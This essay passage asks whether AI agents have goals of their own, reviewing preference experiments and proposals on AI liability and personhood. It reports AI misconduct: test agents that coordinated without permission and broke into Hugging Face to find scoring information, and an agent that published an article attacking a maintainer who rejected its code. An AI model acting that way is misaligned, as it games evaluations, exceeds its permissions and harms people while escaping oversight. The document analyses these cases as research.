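General-purpose language agents don't refute the argument, since developers deliberately trained them to handle many kinds of request. But their inclination to do what people ask can produce many different goals. Combined with a request and some beliefs about airlines, it produces the goal of finding a flight, and in another conversation, the goal of fixing a program. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil hold that every autonomous system starts with goals it was given, and that agents differ from other autonomous systems by developing new ones along the way. Language agents do develop new subgoals, though these usually depend on somebody's request.

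The argument does not settle whose goals these are. On this argument, the rabbit's broad desires also came from outside, through natural selection, but we don't conclude that its hunger belongs to something else.

### Tests that survive

A goal can be a machine's own even if it came from others, a designer intended it, or someone could rewrite it but hasn't. Three other tests are more useful for deciding whether the goal is the machine's own.

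The first is persistence, meaning that a goal keeps guiding the system when the wording of a request or the surroundings change. The Lisbon goal does not persist once the user deletes the request, while the CoinRun program kept heading for the end of the level in new surroundings. Persistence is not enough for responsibility, since Sally's implanted cruelty might last for years without making her responsible for it. Experiments are needed to find out whether the preferences of present language models persist.

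The second test is whether the system itself can revise the goal. This can't be a requirement for every goal, because a newborn cannot revise her hunger. It is better treated as a sign of stronger ownership, such as the baker's daughter has when she decides to teach. She doesn't revise all her standards at once, which Courtenage and Sripada rightly say no system can do. A system passes if it can change one goal in light of others and the change lasts. The CoinRun program fails, while a language agent that reconsiders a plan and rewrites its notes passes to a limited extent, as long as no one clears its memory.

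A goal passes the third test, independence from any user's aim, if it would guide the system even when no user wanted it to. The goal need not conflict with anyone's wishes, so passing requires less than the power to refuse. The CoinRun program's goal passes, and a developer's principle against lying can pass too, though it still depends on the developer.

A possible example in a language model comes from tests that Anthropic ran before releasing some of its Claude models. According to Doug Smith, the models showed a strong preference against continuing conversations with persistently abusive users. He says Anthropic had not scripted this preference and later let its deployed models end such conversations. Smith accepts that training caused the preference. If it also persists across different kinds of conversation, its origin in training would be no reason to say that it belongs to someone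 else.

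## Whether present AI systems have stable wants

Suppose a model ends conversations with abusive users. It might have a lasting preference for avoiding abuse, or it might only be reacting to certain words. If the preference is real, the model should still leave when the user insults it in politer language, whether it is fixing a program or chatting casually. It should sometimes leave even when that means giving up something else it usually chooses, such as finishing a task. The network's internal activity should also help researchers predict when it will leave.

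No single result of this kind would be enough to show whether a system has stable wants. A thermostat reacts to the cold reliably in every room, but it has only one goal, so it can never give up one thing for another. People often contradict themselves when someone rewords a question, but we don't conclude that they want nothing. Most experiments on language models measure consistency, which is much easier to test than willingness to give up one thing for another.

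### Fitting a scale to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair of outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

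They then tried to place all the outcomes on a single scale. Each outcome x gets an average utility, μ(x), and a variance, σ²(x), which allows for some inconsistency. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The function Φ turns a gap in utility into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and larger gaps bring the probability closer to 100%. Suppose two models choose between a parrot, a kayak and an umbrella, with the invented percentages below. Suppose also that every variance is 0.5, so the denominator is 1.

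| Choice | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot over kayak | 69% | 69% |
| Kayak over umbrella | 84% | 84% |
| Parrot over umbrella | 93% | 40% |

For Model 1, we can give the umbrella a utility of 0, the kayak 1 and the parrot 1.5. The gaps are then 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the formula gives exactly the percentages in the table. Model 2 usually chooses the parrot over the kayak, the kayak over the umbrella, and the umbrella over the parrot. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility scale can reproduce them.

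The scale could fit poorly, because it has only 1,000 numbers to adjust and 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable, and that cycles appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples for the largest models. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in each pair, cycles would appear in about a quarter of triples.

They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. A simple statistical model also learned to estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, and its estimates were more accurate for larger networks.

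These results make it hard to dismiss the models' answers as random. But the researchers averaged over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would score 50% on every pair and look indifferent. The orderly ranking therefore describes the averages, and individual answers may still be unstable. The models also never received any of the options, so the study mainly measures stated preferences.

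### When the wording changes

Small changes in a question can reverse a model's answer. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever would kill one person to save several. The wordings included "Should I pull the lever?" and a question about whether pulling it was morally permissible. Changes in wording shifted the models' answers by 69 to 100 percentage points.

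The models' moral outlook may not have changed between the two questions, because a request for advice may trigger a trained refusal that a question about permissibility does not. The paper concludes that no wording gives privileged access to the disposition researchers want to measure.

Models also differ in how easily their answers change. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gave 30 models choices between short-term and long-term options, and varied the order of the options, their labels and the surrounding story. Some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points from one story to another, while other models' choices barely changed. Changing the order affected the Claude models most when the delay was 20 to 50 years.

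*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single set of dollar values could explain all of a model's answers about items and prices, and found that the answers depended on how the question was asked. It adds that framing also affects how much people say they would pay. It is therefore fairer to compare a model's consistency with that of people than with a perfect standard.

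*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reworded test items in ways that changed their meaning. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, but GPT-4's moved by only 0.42 and Llama 3.1's by 1.18. The models looked more stable than the people, perhaps because they missed the change in meaning. A traveller with a stable want to be in Lisbon by Friday should give the same answer whichever flight we mention first, but a different answer if the airline moves one of the flights to Saturday.

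Even a result that holds after rewording may not be evidence of a want. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) repeated its tests on ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with altered instructions and word lists, and Gemini's measured preference for Gemini stayed strong under three rewordings. But these tests use lists of positive and negative words, so they may measure which words are associated in the model's training data rather than what the model would try to bring about.

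### One ranking or several

Suppose a model has one ranking of its options and sometimes makes random slips. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time, because A and C are further apart in the ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and found that all of them broke this rule too often for random slips to explain, even when the wording and the order were fixed.

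For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman. But when the choice was between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly preferred that the car hit the old woman.

This is consistent with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues reported, because a model that chose A over C 60% of the time would break the rule without producing a cycle. The seven models were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found more cycles in less capable models.

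Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several rankings, each consistent, and draws on one of them each time it answers. They call this a "parliament of thoughts" and attribute it to training text by millions of people who disagree. On the car dilemmas, their method found about one ranking in Gemma 4 31B, nearly five in DeepSeek-R1 14B, and 2.6 in the human answers.

The proposal is plausible for moral dilemmas, but the same irregularities appeared when the models compared the populations of American cities. OLMo 3 7B seemed to have nearly five rankings of city size, which differing values cannot explain because city size is a matter of fact. Some of the structure must therefore come from how models recall and compare things. Chawla and colleagues say that the models behave as if they had several rankings, but make no claim about the mechanism.

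### Making models do the work they choose

A model that says it would like a kayak doesn't have to act on that preference, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models perform the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. Each model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then began the task.

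In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as alphabetizing 40 words or 80. Some jobs were tedious, like alphabetizing, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. For outputs of the same length, models were more likely to choose the short version of a tedious job than of a creative one, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

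In another test, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote 20 by letting models write about anything they liked and then working out what question would produce similar text. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions, as the researchers called them, to every other category. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. The measured gap implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

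Using tasks that models had to carry out, Wang and colleagues confirmed that preference cycles become rarer as models become more capable. This is the strongest replication of that finding because the models' choices affected what they did next. Several models also strongly favoured an option because it was listed first or second, and the researchers had to remove this effect statistically.

The leisure result is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers built those questions from text that models tend to produce anyway, so choosing them might show only that a model favours its most likely output. It is also unclear whether doing the chosen task is a burden. Sorting 160 words is a burden to someone who finds it boring, but the experiment was meant to find out whether a model would rather avoid it.

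According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic has run similar studies. Its reports on Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos measure task preferences on five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency. These studies cover only one family of models. Across the models they tested, Wang and colleagues found a preference for questions where a good answer would help a lot and an aversion to those that risked harm. Since developers train models to be helpful and harmless, we would expect such findings whether training produced preferences or only behaviour.

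A forced choice also cannot show that a model wants either option, since a prisoner who must choose between two unpleasant jobs can rank them without wanting either. *Social Priors* (October 2026) uses a similar design but lets models opt out. It also varies who benefits from each task, so the same list might be for a user, for the model itself or for nobody. If a model sorted words for a user but opted out when nobody would read the result, its preference would seem to be for being useful rather than for sorting.

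### Rewards that don't motivate

We can often test what people want by offering it to them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tried this with models by telling them that their work would lead to an outcome they had ranked high or low. The models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems when promised an outcome they favoured, 59.5% when promised one they disfavoured, and 57.3% when promised nothing. The promises had no reliable effect on mathematics problems or image generation either.

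If a person said she would love a kayak but worked no harder to earn one, we might doubt that she wanted it. But a model that works no harder for a promised reward may already be doing its best, or may not treat the promise as credible. The result counts against the simple view that the utilities measured by forced choices drive everything a model does, but it doesn't show that the model has no preferences about the work itself.

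*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) let models choose between options in a simple environment and attached costs and rewards in coins to some of them. A model that gives up its favourite content for coins may be trading one want against another, or it may only be collecting coins because that is what players normally do in games. The paper argues that if models were only doing the latter, their behaviour should look uniform across models and conditions, but it presents its findings only as a proof of concept.

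### Trying hard at a given task

A system might pursue a goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a goal that someone gives them. Their measure is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices would give 15 cm, its abilities would allow 19 cm, and it builds a tower of 17 cm, its score is 0.5. A weak model can score 1 if it fully uses its abilities.

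The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a simulated world of blocks. Measurements of each block were unreliable, so a careful builder would measure several times. The models took many measurements when their only task was to estimate a block's height, but every model took fewer when the measuring was part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block again, then carried on with one measurement of each.

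Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an encouraging prompt improved performance somewhat, and a prompt suggesting that the answer didn't matter made it worse.

A model with a low score may still have goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, and this could compete with the goal in the prompt, much as a person's wish to save energy competes with her job. They tested only goals given in the prompt, using models from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about the agents that companies were running in 2026.

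*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested one agent in changed versions of the same environment. The agent coped well when the changes left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant features that resembled goals could mislead it. It seems to pursue its goal, though imperfectly. A person who wants to reach the exit may also follow a misleading sign, but if she followed every such sign, we would start to doubt that she wanted to reach it.

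### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed much more persistence. OpenAI had been testing them on cyber-security tasks, many of which could not be solved in the required way. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the incident. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 took part in the attack. Around 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

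The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, which gives some evidence of what motivated them. The investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could have several reasons. The system found that 97 were looking for information about how the test would be scored, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 for ways to help other agents or return their help. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

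Social Europe interprets the agents' behavior as obedience rather than agency, even when they "sacrificed" their own runs for the others. On this reading, training had taught the models to cooperate, and "sacrifice" is only a human word they have learned to use.

The agents did not do what they were told, which is a difficulty for this reading. They were instructed to solve each task in a specified way, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task. They seem to have pursued a passing score instead, much as the CoinRun program pursued the end of the level instead of the coin. Training may well have given them this goal, but nobody had asked them to pursue it in this way.

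Their strategies also changed with the evidence. Agents dropped other projects when the attack began to look promising, and one that had been coordinating the other agents seemed to lose interest in the attack when it turned out not to help with that agent's own aim. On the functional view, this is good evidence of a goal. But many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help them and seem to have joined in the hope of finding something useful.

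The help they gave one another is harder to interpret. Some agents ran experiments to get information for the group, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. Another set up such an experiment, then removed it because it judged the risk to its own task too high. Agents that weigh a benefit to others against a loss to themselves appear to have preferences about both. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, but the investigators did not examine whether this explained the behaviour.

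The refusals are weaker evidence than they first appear. Social Europe mentions a minority that refused, but Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that declined to take part and another that limited what it did. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. This fits the article's explanation that the refusals were random variation.

In a more interesting case, an agent could have emailed a real person to ask for access to some data. It asked the other agents first, and did not send the email after one of them objected that this would be manipulation. These agents had accepted the break-in but still treated deceiving a person as a further step. This is a single incident, and repeated trials could show whether they would do so consistently.

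### Preference, role-play, imitation or habit

Such behaviour has several possible explanations. The model might itself have a preference, meaning a lasting state that steers its actions towards an outcome. It might be playing a character that has the preference. It might be reproducing what people typically write in such a situation, or training might have strengthened a response that it now gives whatever the result.

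Language models can write in many voices, and one asked to play a bored clerk will complain about the filing. On the role-play explanation, the helpful assistant that most users meet may be another such character, which training has made the default. In that case, an assistant's dislike of sorting words would belong to the character rather than the model, just as jealousy on stage belongs to Othello and not the actor.

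A consistent ranking does not show whether a model's preferences are its own or part of a role. Mazeika and colleagues used a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, to simulate the preferences of more than 30 politicians and other political entities, and the results separated clearly into left and right. A model can therefore produce orderly preferences while simulating someone else. To separate role-play from preference, researchers would have to change the character and see which preferences remain. If a model still avoided tedious work when told to play a clerk who loves filing, its aversion would not depend on the role.

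The contrast between a model's wants and those of the character it plays may matter less than it seems. An actor goes home after the play and wants other things, but a model that played the same character in every conversation and acted on that character's wants might have no other wants. On the functional view, the character's preferences would then be the system's.

Imitation is a very good explanation for the tone of what models write. One agent that found the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!", which is almost no evidence that it was excited, since it could be imitating what people write. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the tendency to perceive a mind behind such language "linguistic pareidolia", after our tendency to see faces in clouds. They claim only that fluent language can create an impression stronger than the evidence,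 not that every attribution of a mental state to a machine is mistaken.

Imitation could also explain the aversion to tedious tasks, because people complain about boring work far more than they praise it. Wang and colleagues argue that the aversion is hard to trace to training objectives, since training often rewards models for doing tedious work. This is a reason to doubt that rewards alone produced it, but models could still have picked it up from the text they were first trained on. The aversion also grows with capability, but this doesn't rule out imitation, because a more capable model may also be a better imitator.

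Similar behaviour can have different causes in a machine and a person. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes this point about language models that seem to reproduce a known human bias in decisions, and concludes that prompting alone gives weak evidence of what happens inside them. Researchers must also examine the models' internal activity. But finding a preference there would not rule out role-play, since a model that predicts what a politician would choose must also represent the politician's preferences somehow. A better test would be to alter the representation and check whether the model's choices changed as predicted.

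Habit is easier to separate from preference. Psychologists distinguish the two by changing how much an outcome is worth. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they let it eat its fill. It will then press less if it was acting to get the food, and keep pressing if the action has become a habit. Similarly, if a language agent checks the price twice because it wants to save the traveller money, it should stop when she says her employer is paying and the price doesn't matter.

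By this test, the Hugging Face agents seem to have had more than a fixed habit, because at least some of them changed what they were doing when it stopped looking useful. Imitation of human text does not easily explain this change either. Role-play is still a possible explanation, since an agent playing a determined hacker might have done the same things.

It also doesn't show whether the same models would seek a high score as persistently in other work, because the investigators did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Their agents could hold on to a goal for days, but a new run with a different task might have pursued something else. More general tendencies seem to persist between runs, such as a dislike of tedious work or a readiness to do what a prompt asks. A person's character also consists largely of such tendencies, but she has one life in which to act on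 them, whereas one run of a model can join an attack while another refuses.

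## Whether a thing that wants nothing can answer for its acts or take part in politics

Suppose one run of a model joins an attack on a company while another refuses. It is hard to see what blaming the first run would achieve. A person who had taken part could explain herself, pay for the damage and resolve to do better. But the run has ended, it never owned anything, and the attack left the model's weights unchanged.

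### Responding to norms

In her essay *Agency*, the political theorist Sharon Krause observes that Hurricane Katrina caused great misery in New Orleans, but nobody holds the hurricane accountable. She thinks we reserve accountability for agents because, unlike a hurricane, they can respond to ideas about what ought to be, including principles of justice and the claims of other people.

Language agents sometimes hold back from an act after a moral objection. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent held back an email to a real person after another agent objected that it would be manipulation. But a system can react to the word "manipulation" without responding to what is wrong with manipulating people. If the agent was responding to what is wrong with it, it should also hold back when someone objects in different words, and it should sometimes think of the objection without help.

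In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit set out more exact conditions for responsibility, which Dai applies to language models. An agent must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control to choose between them. List and Pettit consider these conditions necessary and sufficient.

Suppose a language agent booking a family's trip could save €40 by telling the airline that a thirteen-year-old is eleven. It faces a choice between honesty and fraud. It has the girl's date of birth in its working text and can explain why lying to the airline would be wrong, though critics doubt that it understands its own explanation. It also fills in the form, so the age the airline receives depends on what it does.

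Dai has doubts about control. Her point that writing is not the same as acting does not apply here, because the booking agent submits the form. But she adds that a model that chooses only its next piece of text could be responsible only for individual pieces, and many harms are wider patterns. For example, ten thousand runs might each recommend a good hotel and together take most of the trade away from a poor district, a result that no single run chose or could have detected.

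People contribute to patterns like this too. Krause argues that if we accept blame only for what we intended and controlled, nobody will answer for pollution or for racial bias, which persist because many people add to them without meaning to. She therefore wants to hold people accountable for more than they control. But people can learn about the pattern and change what they do, whereas a run that ends after one booking cannot. The company that operates the agents can examine all ten thousand recommendations, which is a good reason to hold it accountable for the pattern.

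### Moral zombies

In 2021 Carissa Véliz argued that algorithms are "moral zombies". In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz holds that algorithms are not sentient and so cannot be autonomous or responsive to moral reasons, because an agent has to feel the pull of such reasons. On her view, a machine that has never felt pain might know that a shove would hurt someone, but it would not feel this as a reason not to shove. Semler (2025) describes her view and argues against it in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford thesis that Véliz co-supervised.

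Semler replies by dividing responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can walk home by a short path, on which he would injure a bystander, or a longer one, on which he would injure nobody. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against the short path, and be able to change his route because of it. Semler argues that none of this requires feeling. People usually feel something when they make such choices, but she thinks this is only how humans happen to do it. We can reason coolly about what is right, and strong feelings sometimes lead us to the wrong answer. If we learned that a woman had made a long series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not conclude that she was unresponsive to moral reasons.

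She treats moral understanding similarly. A teacher checks whether students understand a topic by asking them to explain it and apply it to something new, without looking for any particular feeling in them. The feeling of understanding is also unreliable, since people often have it about things they don't understand.

Semler's examples are less persuasive for a being that has never felt anything. She says that someone who has never lost anyone can still have the concept of grief, but that person has presumably been sad about something. She answers that moral understanding often goes far beyond our own experience. That is true, but people start from some experience, and a machine might have none.

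Semler does not think any existing AI system is a moral agent. She argues that present systems lack mental states, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would dispute for language agents, and that their moral competence is minimal. She also thinks that a moral agent without consciousness could not play every role in the moral community. One role it could not play might be that of the remorseful offender. A machine that had cheated someone could return the money and explain what it did, but it could not feel sorry, even if the victim wanted it to.

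### When a fine deters

Dai also doubts that anyone could penalise a language model. A penalty is supposed to change how an agent behaves in future, but she thinks we can only improve a model. Improving it requires knowing how it ought to behave, and does not help when the model does what its makers intended and still causes harm.

Penalties seem to require desire, because a fine deters someone only if the expected loss affects her choice, and a thing that wants nothing has nothing to lose.

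Suppose a language agent runs a small travel business, and its only goal is to arrange as many trips as it can. It spends €10 on computing for each trip. By lying about children's ages, it could arrange ten more trips than it otherwise would. There is a 10% chance that an airline will find out and that a court will fine the business. Every €10 lost means one trip fewer, so

expected trips lost = 0.1 × (money lost ÷ 10)

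| Fine | Money in the account | Expected trips lost | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | €5,000 | 5 | Yes |
| €2,000 | €5,000 | 20 | No |
| €2,000 | €500 | 5 | Yes |
| €2,000, which the owner repays | €5,000 | 0 | Yes |

With €5,000 in the account, the agent lies if the fine is €500 and tells the truth if it is €2,000. With only €500 in the account, it lies however large the fine is, because the court cannot take more than the business has. If the owner always refills the account, no fine has any effect.

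The agent in this example does not dread the fine or mind paying it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make the same point in general terms in *How to Count AIs*. An AI agent needs resources, especially computing power, to pursue any goal, so a court that can take its resources can influence what it does. Arbel and colleagues say that for this to work, the agent only has to recognise that it will fail without resources, and need not care about its own existence or fear sanctions.

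The agent still needs a goal. It desires to arrange trips, in Smith's broad sense of the word. A fine would have no effect on the planner that lists the steps to Lisbon and is indifferent to whether anyone takes them. The goal also has to last until the penalty arrives. If an agent's only aim is to get one family to Lisbon by Friday, a court case the following March cannot deter it.

Holding an agent to account can involve compensation and blame as well as deterrence. Compensation requires less of the agent than deterrence does, since a court can pay a victim with money held by something that has no goals. Blame seems to require more. An agent that is honest only because fines mean fewer trips will lie whenever it is sure that nobody will find out, so it responds to the penalty and not to the reason for having one. We fine companies even though many of them may behave the same way.

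### A company run by machines

*How to Count AIs* (March 2026) uses the argument about resources to support a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp". Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name.

The article opens with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, two FBI agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the models no longer exist by then, and nobody can establish which system approved the connection or how many AI agents took part.

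A court in this position has to find a responsible human, and Arbel and colleagues think it should also be able to penalise the right AI agent. They compare AI systems to identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame for both. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, a court has to punish both. To deter agents, then, the law has to separate or group them by their goals.

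Arbel and colleagues do not expect officials to work out what those goals are. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and whatever an AI system did with the key would legally be the A-corp's act. The system holding the key could grant limited permissions, such as letting a copy spend up to $100. It would have a strong reason to give wide powers only to systems that shared its goals, since any other system might spend the money on something else. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, so Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that last to behave like single agents with coherent goals.

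The proposal would make it easier to compensate victims, because every A-corp would have a registered human owner and property that a court could seize. Its effect on the machines' behaviour is less certain. The proposal assumes that the systems in charge have lasting goals and take distant penalties into account, and the evidence that present models have such goals is mixed. To show that models respond to penalties, the article refers sceptics to an online simulation where they can change the payoffs and watch what models do. But a model may respond in the simulation because it is good at playing a calculating manager, and the same model might never think about lawsuits while running a real warehouse. In an earlier experiment, models solved no more programming problems when researchers promised them an outcome the models had ranked highly. That outcome was unrelated to the work, though,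 whereas a fine on an A-corp would threaten the work itself.

Arbel and colleagues also argue that even if no system anticipates the fines, A-corps that keep incurring them will go bankrupt and disappear. But an owner could start another A-corp the next day with the same model, which would make the same mistakes unless somebody had noticed the cause. Bankruptcy also removes only the A-corps that get caught, so some survivors may just be good at hiding what they do.

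The largest gap is in the third row of the table. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which an owner normally risks only what she has put into the A-corp. If she put in very little, no fine could deter the A-corp. They reply that courts can already make owners pay personally when a company has too little capital or hides a fraud, and that people who negligently create a harmful system would remain liable for it. This reply is reasonable, but it means much of the deterrence would apply to humans, who do want things.

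### Laws that need no machine desires

Other lawyers would hold humans responsible from the start. Arbel and colleagues quote Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots cause benefits or injuries. Balkin developed this approach with Ian Ayres in a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, so they might not cover harm done by a program without intentions. Ayres and Balkin therefore recommend objective standards, under which a court can ask whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care to reduce its risks. Similarly, a court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without asking what the dog intended.

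Contract law had a comparable solution long before language agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 adds that the program's action must be legally attributable to the person bound by the contract. If a traveller's language agent and an airline's booking system agree on a fare, the contract is between the traveller and the airline, and neither program has to want anything or be a legal person.

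Idaho passed a law against treating AI as a legal person in 2022, and Utah did the same in 2024. Both laws also cover animals, and Utah's covers bodies of water, so it would prevent legal personhood like that of New Zealand's Whanganui River. An Ohio legislator introduced a bill in 2025 that would have gone further, declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from marrying, owning property or managing a company.

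A law that only denies personhood to AI might still allow A-corps, because the legal person would be a company with human owners, but the Ohio bill would have barred AI systems from running that company. Ordinary company law is also an obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires directors to be natural persons.

Arbel and colleagues argue that holding only humans liable is not enough. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree under a legal system that can punish Wal-Mart but not him. Wal-Mart could not have watched him every minute, but he could have chosen not to kill. They think users of AI agents will often be in Wal-Mart's position, because people use agents so that they don't have to supervise every step.

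The comparison works better for users than for developers. A developer trains its model and can retrain or withdraw it, whereas Wal-Mart did not create its employee and cannot alter his character. Making developers liable might therefore prevent harms that an employer could not prevent. Prevention is harder when anyone can download and change the model, because the developer can no longer withdraw it.

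### Passing the blame to a machine

A common worry about AI personhood is that it would give people an excuse. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion piece by a bioethicist, describes a case in which someone has already offered such an excuse. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent. The agent then researched him and published an article that portrayed his decision as prejudiced. The person responsible for the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and told him it had acted on its own with little oversight.

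The bioethicist calls this kind of excuse "responsibility laundering" and thinks personhood would make it official. The piece proposes "authorized agency" instead. Every agent would have a precise list of what it may do, and a publicly named human would remain answerable for it even if it went beyond the list. That person could always stop the agent, and anyone investigating a harmful act could trace it to her.

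Like authorised agency, the A-corp would involve limited permissions, a record of who authorised what, and an owner whom investigators could identify, so the person behind the agent in Shambaugh's case could not have stayed anonymous. The main difference is that an owner answers for whatever her agent does under authorised agency, whereas limited liability might have allowed Shambaugh to recover only what was in the A-corp's account. The worry about laundering is therefore mostly about limited liability, which a legal person need not have. Arbel and colleagues say they would accept unlimited liability for owners if experience showed that it was necessary.

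The bioethicist also claims that an AI agent cannot truly bear a sanction, repair damage or apologise. The claim about repair is too strong, since the agent could have deleted its article and published a correction. It could also bear a sanction, in the sense that a fine would leave it less able to pursue its goal. The claim about apology is more plausible, because an apology usually expresses regret, and the agent might write the words without feeling regret.

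### A stake in the outcome

Dai calls something political when it involves a contest between competing human wills, each of which ought to be respected. The word "human" excludes machines by definition. Without it, machines would still qualify only if their goals conflicted with people's and deserved respect. A chess program's goal conflicts with its opponent's, but she has no duty to accommodate it.

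Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars. A shopkeeper is afraid of losing customers, and a father wants his children to be able to walk to school safely. A language agent could serve as an instrument by sorting residents' letters. It could advise the council by predicting where the traffic would go. It could also represent the father at a meeting he cannot attend. It needs no stake of its own for any of these roles. Dai accepts such uses because the wills that count are still those of the human participants, and mentions research in which language models help to find points on which people agree.

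Having no stake can make an adviser more trustworthy, as Rama said of Diella, but it does not make the advice neutral. The agent can estimate how many sales the shopkeeper would lose and how many accidents the town would avoid. To recommend closing the street, it also has to weigh the accidents against the sales, which is what the residents disagree about. Semler argues that handing moral decisions to AI systems is wrong even when their answers are reliable, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour. If she is right, a council that simply followed its adviser's recommendations would be failing to do its job.

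Representing someone is harder than advising them, because opponents make offers. Suppose the shopkeeper proposes to leave the street open and pay for a crossing guard. The agent has to know whether the father would settle for that, and if he hasn't said, it must guess or ask him. It has nothing of its own to concede, because the children at risk are his.

To be a party to the dispute, a system would need something to lose. If an A-corp delivered parcels along the main street, closing the street would cost it money and make its goal harder to reach, so it might offer to deliver only at night in return for access. This would be real bargaining, even if the A-corp felt nothing. But the council could treat the offer as something to plan around, like a forecast of heavy rain. Whether it should count the A-corp's loss, in addition to those of the owner and customers, depends on whether the system's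 interests matter for their own sake. That might require feeling, even though deterrence does not. On the pleasure theory of desire, for instance, an A-corp without consciousness would have no desires for the council to respect.

Krause's account of political action gives a different reason for doubt. Following Hannah Arendt, she holds that an action begins with one person's initiative and succeeds only if other people take it up. People could take up a language agent's suggestion, and the town might adopt a compromise that no resident had thought of. But for Arendt, people also reveal who they are through the initiatives they take. If the agent would have argued just as hard for the shopkeeper, its speech at the meeting reveals very little about it.

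### AI as the outcome of politics

Dai thinks we should ask about the people who make, contribute to and use an AI system, rather than how ethical the system is. She sees AI as the outcome of a political process, and thinks we should judge that process by how it combines what different people want and by what makes the result legitimate.

Dai objects that training a model on people's preferences between single replies turns those preferences into general rules. Someone might enjoy a reply that mocks a politician without wanting a system with millions of users to mock him every day. She contrasts this with an election, where voters who dislike the result can still accept it because they agreed to majority voting beforehand.

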